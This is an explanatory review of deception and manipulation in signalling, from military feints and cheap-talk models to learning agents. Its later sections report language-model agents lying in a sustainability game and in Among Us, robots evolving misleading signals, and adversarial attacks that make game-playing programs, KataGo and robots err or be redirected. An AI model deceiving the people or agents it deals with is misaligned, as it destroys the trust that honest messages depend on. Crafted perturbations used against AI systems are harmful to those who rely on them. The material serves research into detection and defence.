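Whatever the rival expects, a state does 0.125 better by manipulating. A state that stops alone saves 0.125, but its rival then underrates it by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both states manipulate, they waste a total of 0.25, and both would gain by stopping together. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop doesn't help, because if the rival believed it, the state would gain by manipulating anyway.

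The same arithmetic applies to a state that wants to look weak. If the state usually hides weapons, its rival adds back what it expects to be hidden, so when the state hides nothing, it looks 0.25 stronger than it is. Iraq may have been in this position in December 2002 when, after years of concealing banned weapons, it truthfully declared that it had none.

Better surveillance can make the waste larger or smaller. If the rival counts the parade more accurately, so that the noise has only a third of the variance of strength, *w* rises to 0.75 and the waste to 0.28. If the rival instead learns to spot half of the plywood tanks and subtracts them exactly, manipulation raises the rival's estimate only half as much. The state then chooses a manipulation level of 0.25 and wastes only 0.03.

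A track record also reduces manipulation. In Holmstrom's model, employers put less weight on each new result as they learn more about a manager. If the prior and the noise have equal variances, the first result gets a weight of 1/2 and the tenth only 1/11. By the same logic, the state has most reason to exaggerate when its rival knows least about it, perhaps just after a change of leader or the arrival of a new weapon. Holmstrom showed that the incentive never disappears if ability keeps changing, as military strength does.

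### When observers don't know how much to subtract

The rival in this example knows exactly how much the state will manipulate. In Frankel and Kartik (2019), *Muddled Information*, senders differ in two ways that the observer can't separate. One is the "natural action", what the sender would do if nobody were judging it. The other is "gaming ability", which their slides, *Improving Information*, describe as covering skill at manipulation, private gain from it and willingness to cheat. Credit scores are an everyday example. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, notes that a consumer can improve her score by spreading her spending over several cards, without becoming less likely to default. A lender who sees a good score can't tell whether she is a safe borrower or only knows how scores work.

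Frankel and Kartik (2019) formalize this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, where the signal is *η* + *mβγ*. Here *η* is the natural action, *γ* is gaming ability, *β* is the weight the observer puts on the signal, and *m* now stands for how easily senders can manipulate it. Suppose half of all states never manipulate (*γ* = 0), half do so heavily (*γ* = 2), gaming ability is unrelated to strength, and strength has a variance of 1. With *m* at 1, the best weight for predicting strength from the signal is 1/(1 + *β*²). The observer's weight is consistent with the behaviour it causes only if *β* = 1/(1 + *β*²), which gives a *β* of about 0.682.

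The observer now subtracts the average manipulation, 0.682, from everyone. It underrates the honest states by 0.682 × 0.682, or about 0.47, and overrates the heavy manipulators by the same amount, which is nearly half the standard deviation of strength. These errors cancel out across all states, but each state is still misjudged. An honest state looks weak enough to tempt an attacker, while a heavy manipulator looks strong enough to frighten its neighbours into arming, as happened with the false rocket parade.

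Higher stakes make the confusion worse. If *m* doubles, the weight falls to 0.5, and the signal accounts for 50 percent of the variance in strength instead of 68. Frankel and Kartik show more generally that stronger incentives make the signal reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. They also find that adding observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. Enemies, allies and voters who all watch a missile test may therefore each learn less from it than if only one group were watching. The theory implies that displays are least informative in a crisis, when governments most want to read them.

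A natural experiment in Brazil gives some reason for doubt. *Stakes and Signals*, a 2024 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares similar students who took the same standardized test either as a school accountability exam, with little at stake for them, or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which fits the idea that wealthy students had prepared for it. But the high-stakes scores also better predicted how students did at university.

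That goes against the simple prediction, in which test preparation is unrelated to what universities want to know. Perhaps the students who prepared well also had advantages that helped them later. Similarly, a state able to stage an elaborate deception may also be better organised for war, in which case its rival would be partly right to be impressed. Test scores are very different from military displays, though, and the finding doesn't show whether the same is true of states.

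### Credulous observers

Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) starts from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais and attack Normandy. If a message is cheap talk and one side's gain is the other's loss, a fully rational defender should ignore it, so an attacker would have no reason to lie. Crawford explains such lies by proposing that some players are not fully rational.

In a simplified version, an attacker announces one of two sites and then strikes either one, while the defender can guard only one. Suppose 60 percent of possible defenders believe whatever they hear. A rational attacker always lies. Rational defenders expect this and guard the site he did not name, so he succeeds only against credulous defenders, 60 percent of the time.

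If only 20 percent of defenders are credulous, an attacker who always lied would succeed only 20 percent of the time, so he has to mix lies with the truth. Rational defenders respond by guarding the site he didn't name five times out of eight. The attacker then succeeds half the time whether he lies or not, and the rational defenders protect the credulous ones.

Rational defenders can also be fooled if some attackers are naive. Suppose 70 percent of possible attackers always tell the truth. A defender who knows this but can't tell which attackers are honest does best to believe the announcement, so a liar wins every time.

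The result of the parade example also changes if the rival expects no manipulation, because it then overrates the state's strength by 0.25. If both states make this mistake, each overrates the other by that amount, and both may arm against strength that doesn't exist.

### Why attackers feint when defenders expect it

Managers all want to look talented, so employers can subtract a fixed amount from how talented they appear. But an attacker bound for Normandy wants to look bound for Calais, and vice versa, so a defender who always corrected in the same direction would be wrong half the time. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, called this inverted signalling and used poker as their main example, since a player with a strong hand wants to look weak.

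*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models the problem with two sites. In the simplest case, only one site matters, and only the attacker knows which. He divides one unit of force between them. The defender then receives a report that names one site, and the more force the attacker puts at a site, the more likely the report is to name it. The defender then divides one unit of his own force between the sites. The attacker's payoff is his force at the site that matters minus the defender's force there.

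If the reports are vague, a small detachment is enough to make them unreliable. The attacker always feints, but he keeps most of his force for the real target. In the extreme case, a handful of soldiers at the other site makes the report no better than a coin toss, so the defender splits his force equally and the attacker gains almost 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

If the reports are accurate, small feints don't work because the reports still name the real target. Using a large feint every time would also fail, because the defender would learn to guard the other site. The attacker therefore varies his plan at random. Sometimes he sends everything to the target, and sometimes he uses more than half of his force as the decoy. In the extreme case, the defender sends three-quarters of his force to the site in the report. An all-out attack then gains 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. An attack with just under half the force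 meets only a quarter of the defender's force and gains almost the same. Because the two plans gain about the same, the attacker is willing to choose between them at random.

The defender is right to give the reports some weight, unlike in a cheap-talk game, because the attacker must use real troops to fake one. The attacker's gain falls to zero, its lowest point, at an intermediate level of clarity, where the chance that a report names a site equals that site's share of his force. Beyond that point, clearer reports help him because he needs fewer troops to produce a false one.

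Hendricks and McAfee classify the Normandy landings as a case of vague reports and small feints. The classification fits the ground forces, since much of the army opposite Calais was made of plywood and rubber, and 19 German divisions stayed near Calais after the landing. It fits the bombing less well, since they report that the Allies dropped two bombs at Calais for every one at Normandy.

Feints also occur in business. In the late 1870s a group of oil producers planned a 110-mile pipeline to get around Standard Oil's control of transport in Pennsylvania. They carried out fake surveys so that Standard would not know which route to block. The pipeline surprised Standard when it opened in May 1879. Standard bought the pipeline company in 1883.

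### Displays between armed states

Some of this applies to armies by logic alone. If a state gains from looking strong, and the first small exaggeration has almost no downside, it will exaggerate even when everyone expects it to. It will exaggerate less if its rival can identify the fakes, which is a reason for inspectors to open crates as well as count them.

The idea that governments discount each other's signals by the right amount rests only on an analogy with managers and investors. Employers see thousands of managers and can learn how hard they usually work. American forecasters in the late 1950s were judging a single leader, Khrushchev, and did not know how far to discount his boasts about missiles. The harmless equilibrium probably fits routine displays best, such as an annual parade by a government that has held many of them.

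Governments also usually know their own strength, whereas Holmstrom's manager doesn't know his own talent. In the parade example this makes no difference, because manipulation raises the rival's estimate by the same amount for a strong state as for a weak one. This knowledge can matter when only a few types of sender are possible. In Rasmusen (1997), a monopolist knows whether its market is large, and a potential rival sees only the monopolist's profits, which the monopolist can manipulate. Depending on the numbers, the rival may or may not be able to infer the size of the market from those profits.

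*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a similar choice for a defender that knows whether it is strong or weak. A weak defender that copies the strong one's signal gains *ω* if the attacker backs off, which happens with probability *F*, and loses the cost of the signal, *s*, if the attacker doesn't. It copies every time if *Fω* is at least (1 − *F*)*s*, and only some of the time otherwise. If *F* is 0.6 and *ω* is 100, it copies every time as long as *s* is at most 150. Every equilibrium that could be best for the defender involves some bluffing.

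It also matters whether a display depends on real strength. Observers can learn something about a missile from a test even if nobody manipulates it, so they always have a reason to watch. If a signal consists only of effort and noise, observers can ignore it once everybody stops making the effort. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) has an equilibrium of this type, in which nobody makes any effort. Two states might therefore find it easier to give up purely ceremonial displays than to stop exaggerating their tests.

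The model by Hendricks and McAfee implies that accurate satellites should make feints rarer but larger, because an attacker needs more than half of his force to mislead a clear report. The defender in the model can only move troops between two sites and can't start a war. Between states at peace, however, such a feint would look exactly like preparation for the main attack, and the neighbour might mobilise or strike first. This goes beyond the model, but it gives some reason to worry about feints under close surveillance even though they should happen less often.

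### Programs that learn to manipulate and to discount

A learning agent, a program that adjusts its behaviour based on results, can reach a signal-jamming equilibrium without understanding it. In the parade example, extra manipulation gains *w* − *e* whatever the rival expects, so an agent that keeps doing more of whatever increases its gain will move from 0 towards 0.5. The observer's expectations take time to catch up. If the sender jumps to 0.5 at once and the observer closes half of the remaining gap after each round, the observer overrates the sender by 0.25 in the first round, 0.125 in the second and 0.0625 in the third. The observer is fooled in every round until the learning is over.

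Frankel and Kartik describe a designer who sets a rule, watches people game it, collects new data and sets the rule again, perhaps until the rule stops changing. Under their formula, it might never stop. Suppose the mix of honest and manipulative senders stays the same and the observer starts by trusting the signal fully. With *m* at 1, the observer's weight on the signal goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and gradually settles at 0.68. With *m* at 3, it goes from 1 to 0.1, then 0.92, then 0.12, and ends up alternating forever between about 0.87 and 0.13. A bluff would work very well in the trusting rounds, and in the others the observer would ignore true warnings, as in the cry-wolf effect. With *m* still at 3, an observer that moved only halfway to its new estimate each time would settle at about 0.40.

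These figures follow from the formula, but applying them to real programs is an analogy. They depend on senders adapting fully between rounds and on the observer later learning how strong each sender was. Lenders find out who defaulted, but armies seldom learn a rival's true strength without fighting. In the market-spoofing experiment reported by Hammond and colleagues, the manipulation lost some of its effect against each better detector, which looks more like gradual settling than a swing.

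Frankel and Kartik advise committing in advance to giving the signal less weight than the data seem to justify. With *m* at 1, the best fixed weight is about 0.59, which lowers the average squared error from 0.32 to 0.29. Ignoring the signal altogether gives an error of 1. Ball reaches a similar conclusion, under certain conditions, for scores that combine several features. Frankel and Kartik also cite a field experiment in which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight demonstrated the value of a related method for making decisions from data that people can manipulate.

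A government would find such a commitment hard to keep when an alarming report came in. A designer can fix the weight in a program, but the program must then stop learning from new data about that signal. An observer that re-estimated the weight from data collected while it was 0.59 would raise it to 0.74, which would give the senders a reason to manipulate more.

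## What happens to honest messages when agents learn to deceive?

In the parade example, a state stopped exaggerating at the point where further exaggeration would have cost more than it gained. Cheap talk has no such stopping point because words cost nothing. An audience can therefore stop believing an honest sender who has only words to offer, because a dishonest sender would say the same thing.

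### How much cheap talk can carry

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much a well-informed sender can tell a receiver when the two want slightly different things. Suppose an outpost commander needs between 0 and 100 more soldiers, with every number equally likely, and only he knows how many. Headquarters wants to send exactly that many, but he wants 10 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the number sent and the number it wants. If headquarters believed his figures, he would add 10. If it subtracted 10, he would add 20, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

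A vaguer report can stay honest. Suppose a commander says "few" if he needs fewer than 30 and "many" otherwise. Headquarters then sends the average need for that report, which is 15 for "few" and 65 for "many". A commander who needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he doesn't mind which he says. Anyone who needs fewer prefers 15 and anyone who needs more prefers 65, so nobody gains by lying.

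The table shows how many different messages can stay honest as the commander's wishes move away from those of headquarters, and how much of headquarters' uncertainty (the variance) those messages remove.

| Extra soldiers he wants | Most messages that stay honest | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 96% |
| 5 | 3 | 81% |
| 10 | 2 | 63% |
| 20 | 2 | 27% |
| 25 or more | 1 | none |

At 25, cheap talk conveys no information. Both sides would still send far more soldiers to an outpost that needs 90 than to one that needs 10, but the commander has no believable way to say which one he has.

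Sobel and Crawford showed that every equilibrium in their model divides the possibilities into intervals like this, and that under further assumptions both sides do best, on average, with the largest number of intervals. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) corrected mistakes in one proof, but the theorem stands. The model also allows communication to fail even between close allies. If headquarters ignores every report, the commander has no reason to choose his words carefully, and then headquarters is right to ignore them.

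### The cry-wolf effect in numbers

Suppose an outpost comes under attack in 10 percent of weeks and always raises an alarm when it does. It also raises a false alarm in some fraction *f* of the quiet weeks. When headquarters hears an alarm, the probability of a real attack is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9*f*), which is 0.69 if *f* is 5 percent and 0.18 if *f* is 50 percent.

If headquarters sends help only when an attack is at least 50 percent likely, it stops responding once *f* passes 11 percent. It then ignores true alarms too, even though the outpost has never failed to report an attack. A listener with more to lose may respond when an attack is only 20 percent likely, and it keeps responding until *f* reaches 44 percent.

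Honest senders can suffer for other people's lies. Suppose headquarters hears from ten such outposts and can't tell them apart. Nine raise no false alarms, and one raises an alarm every week. The average *f* is then 10 percent, the probability that an alarm means an attack is 0.53, and headquarters still responds. If a second outpost also starts raising an alarm every week, the probability falls to 0.36, and headquarters stops responding to alarms, including those from the eight honest outposts.

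False alarms can have this effect even when they aren't lies. *AI Deception* distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a program produces false content by mistake and gains nothing from anyone's reaction. The distinction matters to whoever has to fix the program, but in both cases headquarters has to judge how likely an alarm is to be true in the same way.

A clever liar would keep *f* just below 11 percent so that headquarters kept responding. The alarm would still be informative, since it would raise the probability of an attack from 10 to about 50 percent, and silence would still mean that no attack was coming. But headquarters would gain almost nothing from the alarm, because responding is no better than staying put when the probability of an attack is 50 percent.

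### Robots that misled one another

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues evolved simulated robots for 500 generations. Groups of ten searched an arena three metres square that held a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light without penalty. Only eight could feed at once, so a robot that guided others to the food risked losing its own place there.

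The outcome depended on how the researchers bred the robots. Useful signals evolved when group members were genetically identical or when the researchers bred from the best groups. In some runs the robots lit up near food and in others near poison, and either way they generally learned the right response. These groups found more food than groups whose blue lights the researchers had disabled.

When the robots in a group were unrelated and the researchers bred from the best individuals, the robots tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of 20 runs the others were still attracted to blue light, and the false signals made the groups do worse than groups whose lights were disabled.

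Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots' attraction to blue light began because it helped them find food. Early robots flashed at random, and because successful robots gathered around the food, there was more blue light there. Once following the light became common, a robot could reduce the competition for food by flashing somewhere else. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, so the followers seem to have been adapting slowly.

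In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) measured how well the direction of the robots' blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell steeply as robots stopped lighting up near food, but it never reached zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of the robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 percent did so more than half the time.

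Hiding information helps a robot only while others use that information. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near food did a robot less harm. Selection against honest lights therefore weakened before it had removed them all. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, the robots lit up near food a third less often, but the information score did not drop, because more robots were at the food.

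These robots had no language and no concept of lying, and their light started as an accidental clue, not a message. The feedback could still apply elsewhere, since a government also has less reason to invent alarms when people no longer respond to them. But a government may not have hundreds of generations to find the balance, as the robots did.

### Learning agents that found nothing to say

Early experiments with learning agents produced bleaker results. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of programs by trial and error to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each program knew how much it valued each item, but not how much the other did. In some versions, the programs exchanged proposals that became binding if the other side accepted. In others, they could send strings of symbols that committed the sender to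 nothing and had no meaning until the programs gave them one.

When each program pursued only its own reward, the symbols did not help. Pairs obtained 75 percent of the best possible joint reward with them and 77 percent with no communication, and their messages were mostly one symbol repeated. When they could also make binding proposals, they reached 87 percent. Programs that shared a single reward reached 99 percent using only the symbols, against 95 percent without communication. Cao and colleagues took this as support for Sobel and Crawford's result, and guessed that repeated encounters, with a chance to punish liars, would help selfish programs.

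*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, reports similar failures for cheap talk in other games between self-interested agents. But these programs started without a useful language and had to invent one while competing, which is harder than maintaining one.

Agents with conflicting interests can still learn to communicate. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) describes experiments in which a sender and a receiver each wanted the receiver to pick a different point on a circle, and the experimenters varied the distance between the two points. Programs trained with standard methods communicated more when their interests were closer, and communication failed only when the points were about 120 degrees apart, out of a possible 180. The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which the sender's messages change what the receiver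 does without helping the receiver. An experiment that only checks whether messages have an effect would count both as successful communication.

### Twenty language models on a shared planet

Language models start with a common language, so they can lie from the first turn. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) put 20 agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini into a game of up to 40 turns. Each agent owned polluting industry, green industry and armed forces, and each turn it could attack one of its roughly five neighbours to seize industry. Pollution and armed forces used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere.

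In most versions, each agent could announce whom it meant to attack next turn, or that it would attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did, and sorted the announcements into five kinds.

| Kind | Announcement | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest peace | no attack | no attack |
| Honest threat | attack A | attacks A |
| Bluff | attack A | no attack |
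| Diversion | attack A | attacks B |
| Backstab | no attack | attacks A |

Bluffs, diversions and backstabs counted as lies. Lies made up 44 percent of announcements when the instructions did not mention lying and 65 percent when they allowed it. Diversions accounted for most of the increase, rising from 17 to 34 percent of all announcements. Bluffs rose modestly, and backstabs stayed between 0.4 and 2 percent.

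These rates probably overstate the amount of deception, because the study counts any mismatch between an agent's announcement and its next action as a lie. If an agent sincerely threatens a neighbour but backs down after the neighbour builds up its forces, the study records a bluff, even though the neighbour responded sensibly to a real threat. Diversions are harder to explain as changes of mind, though an agent might switch targets because another neighbour had just become weak. The study did not test whether the announcements gave anyone a false belief.

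The announcements seem to have helped preserve the biosphere even though so many were false. It ran out in 40 percent of runs without announcements and in 7 percent with them. But the average share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 percent, and attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run.

Agents with permission to lie also survived more often. Where agents had no record of one another's honesty, the survival rate was 40 percent with permission and 26 percent without it. Lying may not be the reason, because telling a language model that it may lie can change how it plays in other ways, and agents with permission also attacked more. The researchers built the study at a 72-hour workshop and ran all 20 agents on one model, so other models might behave quite differently.

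### Does communication collapse or only degrade?

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) gives the clearest evidence against a general collapse of honest communication. Pairs of language models repeatedly drew on a limited supply, and a round failed if together they took too much. Under competitive conditions, joint efficiency was 63.2 percent for pairs that could talk first and 18.0 percent for pairs that could not. Pairs that could talk stayed within the supply in 69.5 percent of rounds, compared with 21.8 percent for the others. Their messages were also cheap talk, but both sides wanted to avoid a failed round, so they had a reason to be honest. Even so, they reached the best joint result in only 33 percent of competitive rounds. The pairs that could not talk were always two copies of the same model, so the comparison may not be exact for mixed pairs.

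In the video game Among Us, a few impostors secretly kill their crewmates and try to seem innocent when the players meet to vote out suspects. For the paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had 18 language models play a text version. The instructions gave the rules and each player's objective without telling any model to lie, but the models lied anyway. A summary of the paper suggests that the most advanced models won more often because they were better at deceiving, not because they were better at detecting deception. If that holds generally, honest messages would become harder to recognise as models improve.

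Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games and found less dramatic behaviour. Impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers and told few outright lies. They became more evasive under suspicion, but this rarely helped them win. The two findings are compatible because one compares stronger models with weaker ones, while the other concerns whether deceptive talk changed the result.

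Players can also mislead by what they do. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves the game into the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, where agents see images, walk around and talk in meetings. An impostor there might pretend to work at a task, which takes more time than giving a false alibi and carries the risk that other players will notice.

Communication seems to degrade as interests diverge, and to fail completely only when the two sides have too little in common for any message to stay honest. This can happen between enemies, but most rivals share at least a wish to avoid a war that would ruin both. They can honestly communicate something about that wish, though perhaps only in terms as coarse as the commander's "few" and "many".

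### Costly signals

One remedy is to require a sacrifice for each warning. Suppose the outpost commander gains 100 from reinforcements if an attack is coming and 10 if it isn't. If he can raise the alarm only by evacuating a village, which loses him 20, he will do so only when the danger is real, and headquarters can believe him. But he loses the 20 even when his warning is true. The method fails if he gains more than 20 from reinforcements when no attack is coming, because he will then raise false alarms.

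*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel to Sobel and Crawford's model and penalizes the sender for false reports made through it. As that penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk, so a small penalty is unlikely to make much difference. Signals that take substantial resources are also dangerous between armed states, since moving troops to show that a warning is sincere may look like preparing an attack.

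### Verification

If senders can prove what they say, they can still stay silent but can no longer lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this kind of communication as the main alternative to cheap talk in economic theory. Suppose four states have strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, all want to look strong, and each can prove its strength. If rivals assumed that a silent state had the average strength, 2.5, the states with 3 and 4 would speak up. The average among the silent states would then be 1.5, so the state with 2 would speak up too. Only the weakest would stay silent, and its silence would reveal its weakness. This reasoning fails when strong states also have a reason to keep quiet, as Israel does about its nuclear weapons.

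Even an imperfect check can make a warning credible again. Suppose an attack comes in one week in ten and the outpost always reports it, but the outpost also raises false alarms in half of all quiet weeks. Headquarters has an independent sensor that confirms every real attack and exposes nine in ten false alarms. The probability that a confirmed alarm is real is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.69, the same as if there were no sensor and the outpost raised false alarms in only 5 percent of quiet weeks.

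It may be possible to check programs for deception in a way that people can't be checked. According to the summary of *Among Us*, classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected deception in the game very well. An operator could use them to monitor its own agents, but monitoring a rival's agents would require access to the rival's model, which the rival would presumably refuse.

Reliable information does not always improve behaviour. When Bhandary and colleagues told agents how much biosphere was left, agents that had started with plenty preserved 57 percent of it, compared with 73 percent when they didn't know. The paper's abstract says this information reduced depletion, but its results show the opposite. Knowing that the stock was large apparently made the agents less careful.

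### Reputation

If headquarters keeps a record of which of the ten outposts have been honest, it can ignore the two liars and keep listening to the other eight. Cao and colleagues found that programs in a mixed community negotiated better when they could identify their partners.

In the sustainability game, some agents received a summary of how often each neighbour had kept its word. The overall rate of lying hardly changed, but backstabs became rarer still. The share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13 percent to zero, and more agents survived. These summaries seem to have helped the agents cope with one another's lies.

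Reputation protects least against deception when the stakes are high, because deception planners save their best tricks for those situations. A computer program can also start over under a new name much more easily than a government can.

### Penalties

A penalty falls only on liars, so it avoids the waste of costly signals. It deters a false alarm if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain. If the commander gains 10 from an unneeded reinforcement and headquarters catches one false alarm in five, the penalty has to be more than 50. The better headquarters can verify alarms, the smaller the penalty can be.

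They also depend on a good definition of lying. If a penalty applied to every mismatch between words and actions, which is what the sustainability game counts, it would punish an agent that threatened a neighbour and then backed down. Such an agent might attack just to avoid the penalty. Exempting abandoned threats would remove this pressure, but it would also leave every bluffer unpunished.

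## How does an AI agent behave after its perception has been attacked?

In the outpost example, headquarters could doubt an alarm before acting on it. Many trained programs have no such step and turn sensor readings directly into actions. An adversarial attack exploits this with an input or behaviour chosen to make a trained system err, such as a printed pattern in a robot's view or an opponent's bizarre movements.

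### From observation to action

A learning agent's policy is the rule, usually a large neural network, that takes in an observation and gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network until its actions earn a high reward in the situations it encounters, but does not determine what the network will do in situations it never encountered.

Tiny changes can push an input outside what the network has learned. Suppose a simple network steers a drone by adding up the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, too little for a person to notice. If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the total moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel out and the total moves by only about 0.01. Real networks are more complicated, but *Delving into adversarial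 attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found crafted changes about ten times as effective as random noise against trained policies.

Errors then grow because each action shapes the next observation. Suppose a robot has a 1 percent chance at each step of drifting into a situation unlike its training, and can't recover once there. It completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. If an attack raises the chance per step to 5 percent, the success rate falls to 0.6 percent.

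### A model of the attack

The usual model of a learning agent is a Markov decision process. The agent acts in a state *s*, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A discount factor, *γ*, makes later rewards count for less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, add an attacker who shows the agent a false state, *ν*(*s*), chosen from a permitted set of similar states to make the agent's total reward as small as possible. The agent acts on *ν*(*s*), but the next state depends on that action and the true state *s*. For example, a car with a false GPS position may drive into a wall.

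A policy that performs perfectly without an attacker can be the worst possible policy when there is one. Suppose a sentry robot meets soldiers and farmers equally often and scores 1 point for each correct response. If an attacker can make each look like the other, the perfect policy scores 0, while choosing by coin toss scores 0.5 on average. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with three states. They also prove that sometimes no single policy does best in every state against the strongest attacker, so a designer may have to decide which states to protect.

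A theorem limits how much reward the agent can lose under attack. The loss is at most *α* times the largest shift in the agent's action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause, where *α* is 2(1 + *γ*/(1 − *γ*)²) times the largest possible reward. Designers can therefore protect an agent by training it to act almost the same way when observations differ slightly. But the limit is very loose. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99, *α* is about 19,800 times the largest reward, although no agent can lose more than 200 times that reward. The theorem therefore lowers that maximum only if the shift stays below about one percentage point.

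### Failure and control

The attacker in this model wants the agent to get a low reward and doesn't care which actions lead to it. Many experiments have the same aim because failure is easy to score. But an agent that fails at its task still acts in some way, and an attacker who wants a specific action must steer the agent toward it.

Suppose a smuggler wants a coastal sentry robot to overlook his boat, but he cannot control it and can only make it fail. The robot may sit idle, which suits him just as well, or it may fire at a fishing boat from the neighbouring country, which neither he nor the robot's owner wanted. Much of the risk of unintended escalation comes from acts like that, which nobody chose. Control carries some risk too, because an attacker who gets the act he wanted can still misjudge how others will respond.

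### Opponents that confuse their victims

Early experiments altered the images that game-playing programs received. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that changes too small to interfere with human perception significantly lowered the programs' performance, whatever the game or training method. These attacks did not give the attacker control over what the programs did.

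An attacker can seldom edit another agent's camera images, but he can change what they show by moving. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested this on simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3 percent as many steps as the runner's training had taken. The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86 percent of the games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker.

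When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of the time against the same blocker. Hiding a normal blocker's position made the runner do worse. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of these games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to win. The successful blocker had found positions that pushed activity in the runner's network far from its usual patterns.

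Gleave and colleagues trained opponents only to beat other AI agents, without choosing how those victims would lose. In a sumo game, where falling over loses the match, the opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, although two others coped much better. The kneeling opponent posed little threat, so that victim lost mainly through its own attack.

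The same approach worked against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games by leading it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. An average player would have beaten these opponents easily, so a program's great skill in ordinary games is a poor guide to how it will respond to a strange one.

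### How the defences fared

The obvious defence is to train the victim against its attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this, the blocker's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 percent, but a runner trained only this way forgot how to beat a normal blocker. They then trained a new blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new blocker won by lying down and tripping the runner, so the defence did force the attacker to rely on physical contact instead of confusion.

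The Go program KataGo remained vulnerable to an attack even after being trained against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three further defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood freshly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, in which the program fails to recognise that a ring-shaped group of its stones is in danger. Go has fixed rules, perfect information and only two players, so it should be one of the easiest settings in which to build a defence.

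Defences against altered observations have done somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which adversarial training raised an attacked program's score at the video game Pong from −21, the lowest possible, to −5, where a perfect score is +21. Their own method, which keeps the agent's actions steady, made agents considerably more robust and sometimes improved their performance even without an attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) went further by training the agent and its attacker in turn. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) also reported more robust game-playing agents, along with a stronger attack. All these defences assume that the attacker can make only limited changes, which is not true of someone who can put any object in front of a robot.

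### Robots that misread a scene

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written command into movements. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a ball with a specially designed surface in view of such robots, both in simulation and on real machines. The ball reduced the average success rate of two models by 31.2 to 39.9 percent, and to almost zero in complex scenes. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) added a fixed patch to the robot's images after seeing only the start of its task. The patch made the robot misidentify objects and distorted the path of its movements, and the errors compounded over long tasks.

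Both attacks aim to make the agent fail. Controlling it is harder because small errors grow. According to *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an attack changes the robot's early actions, which puts it in positions the attacker did not plan for, where the movements it was meant to copy may no longer be suitable. An attack can match the target movements closely on average and still fail at one critical stage. Steering a stray drone with false satellite signals is hard for much the same reason.

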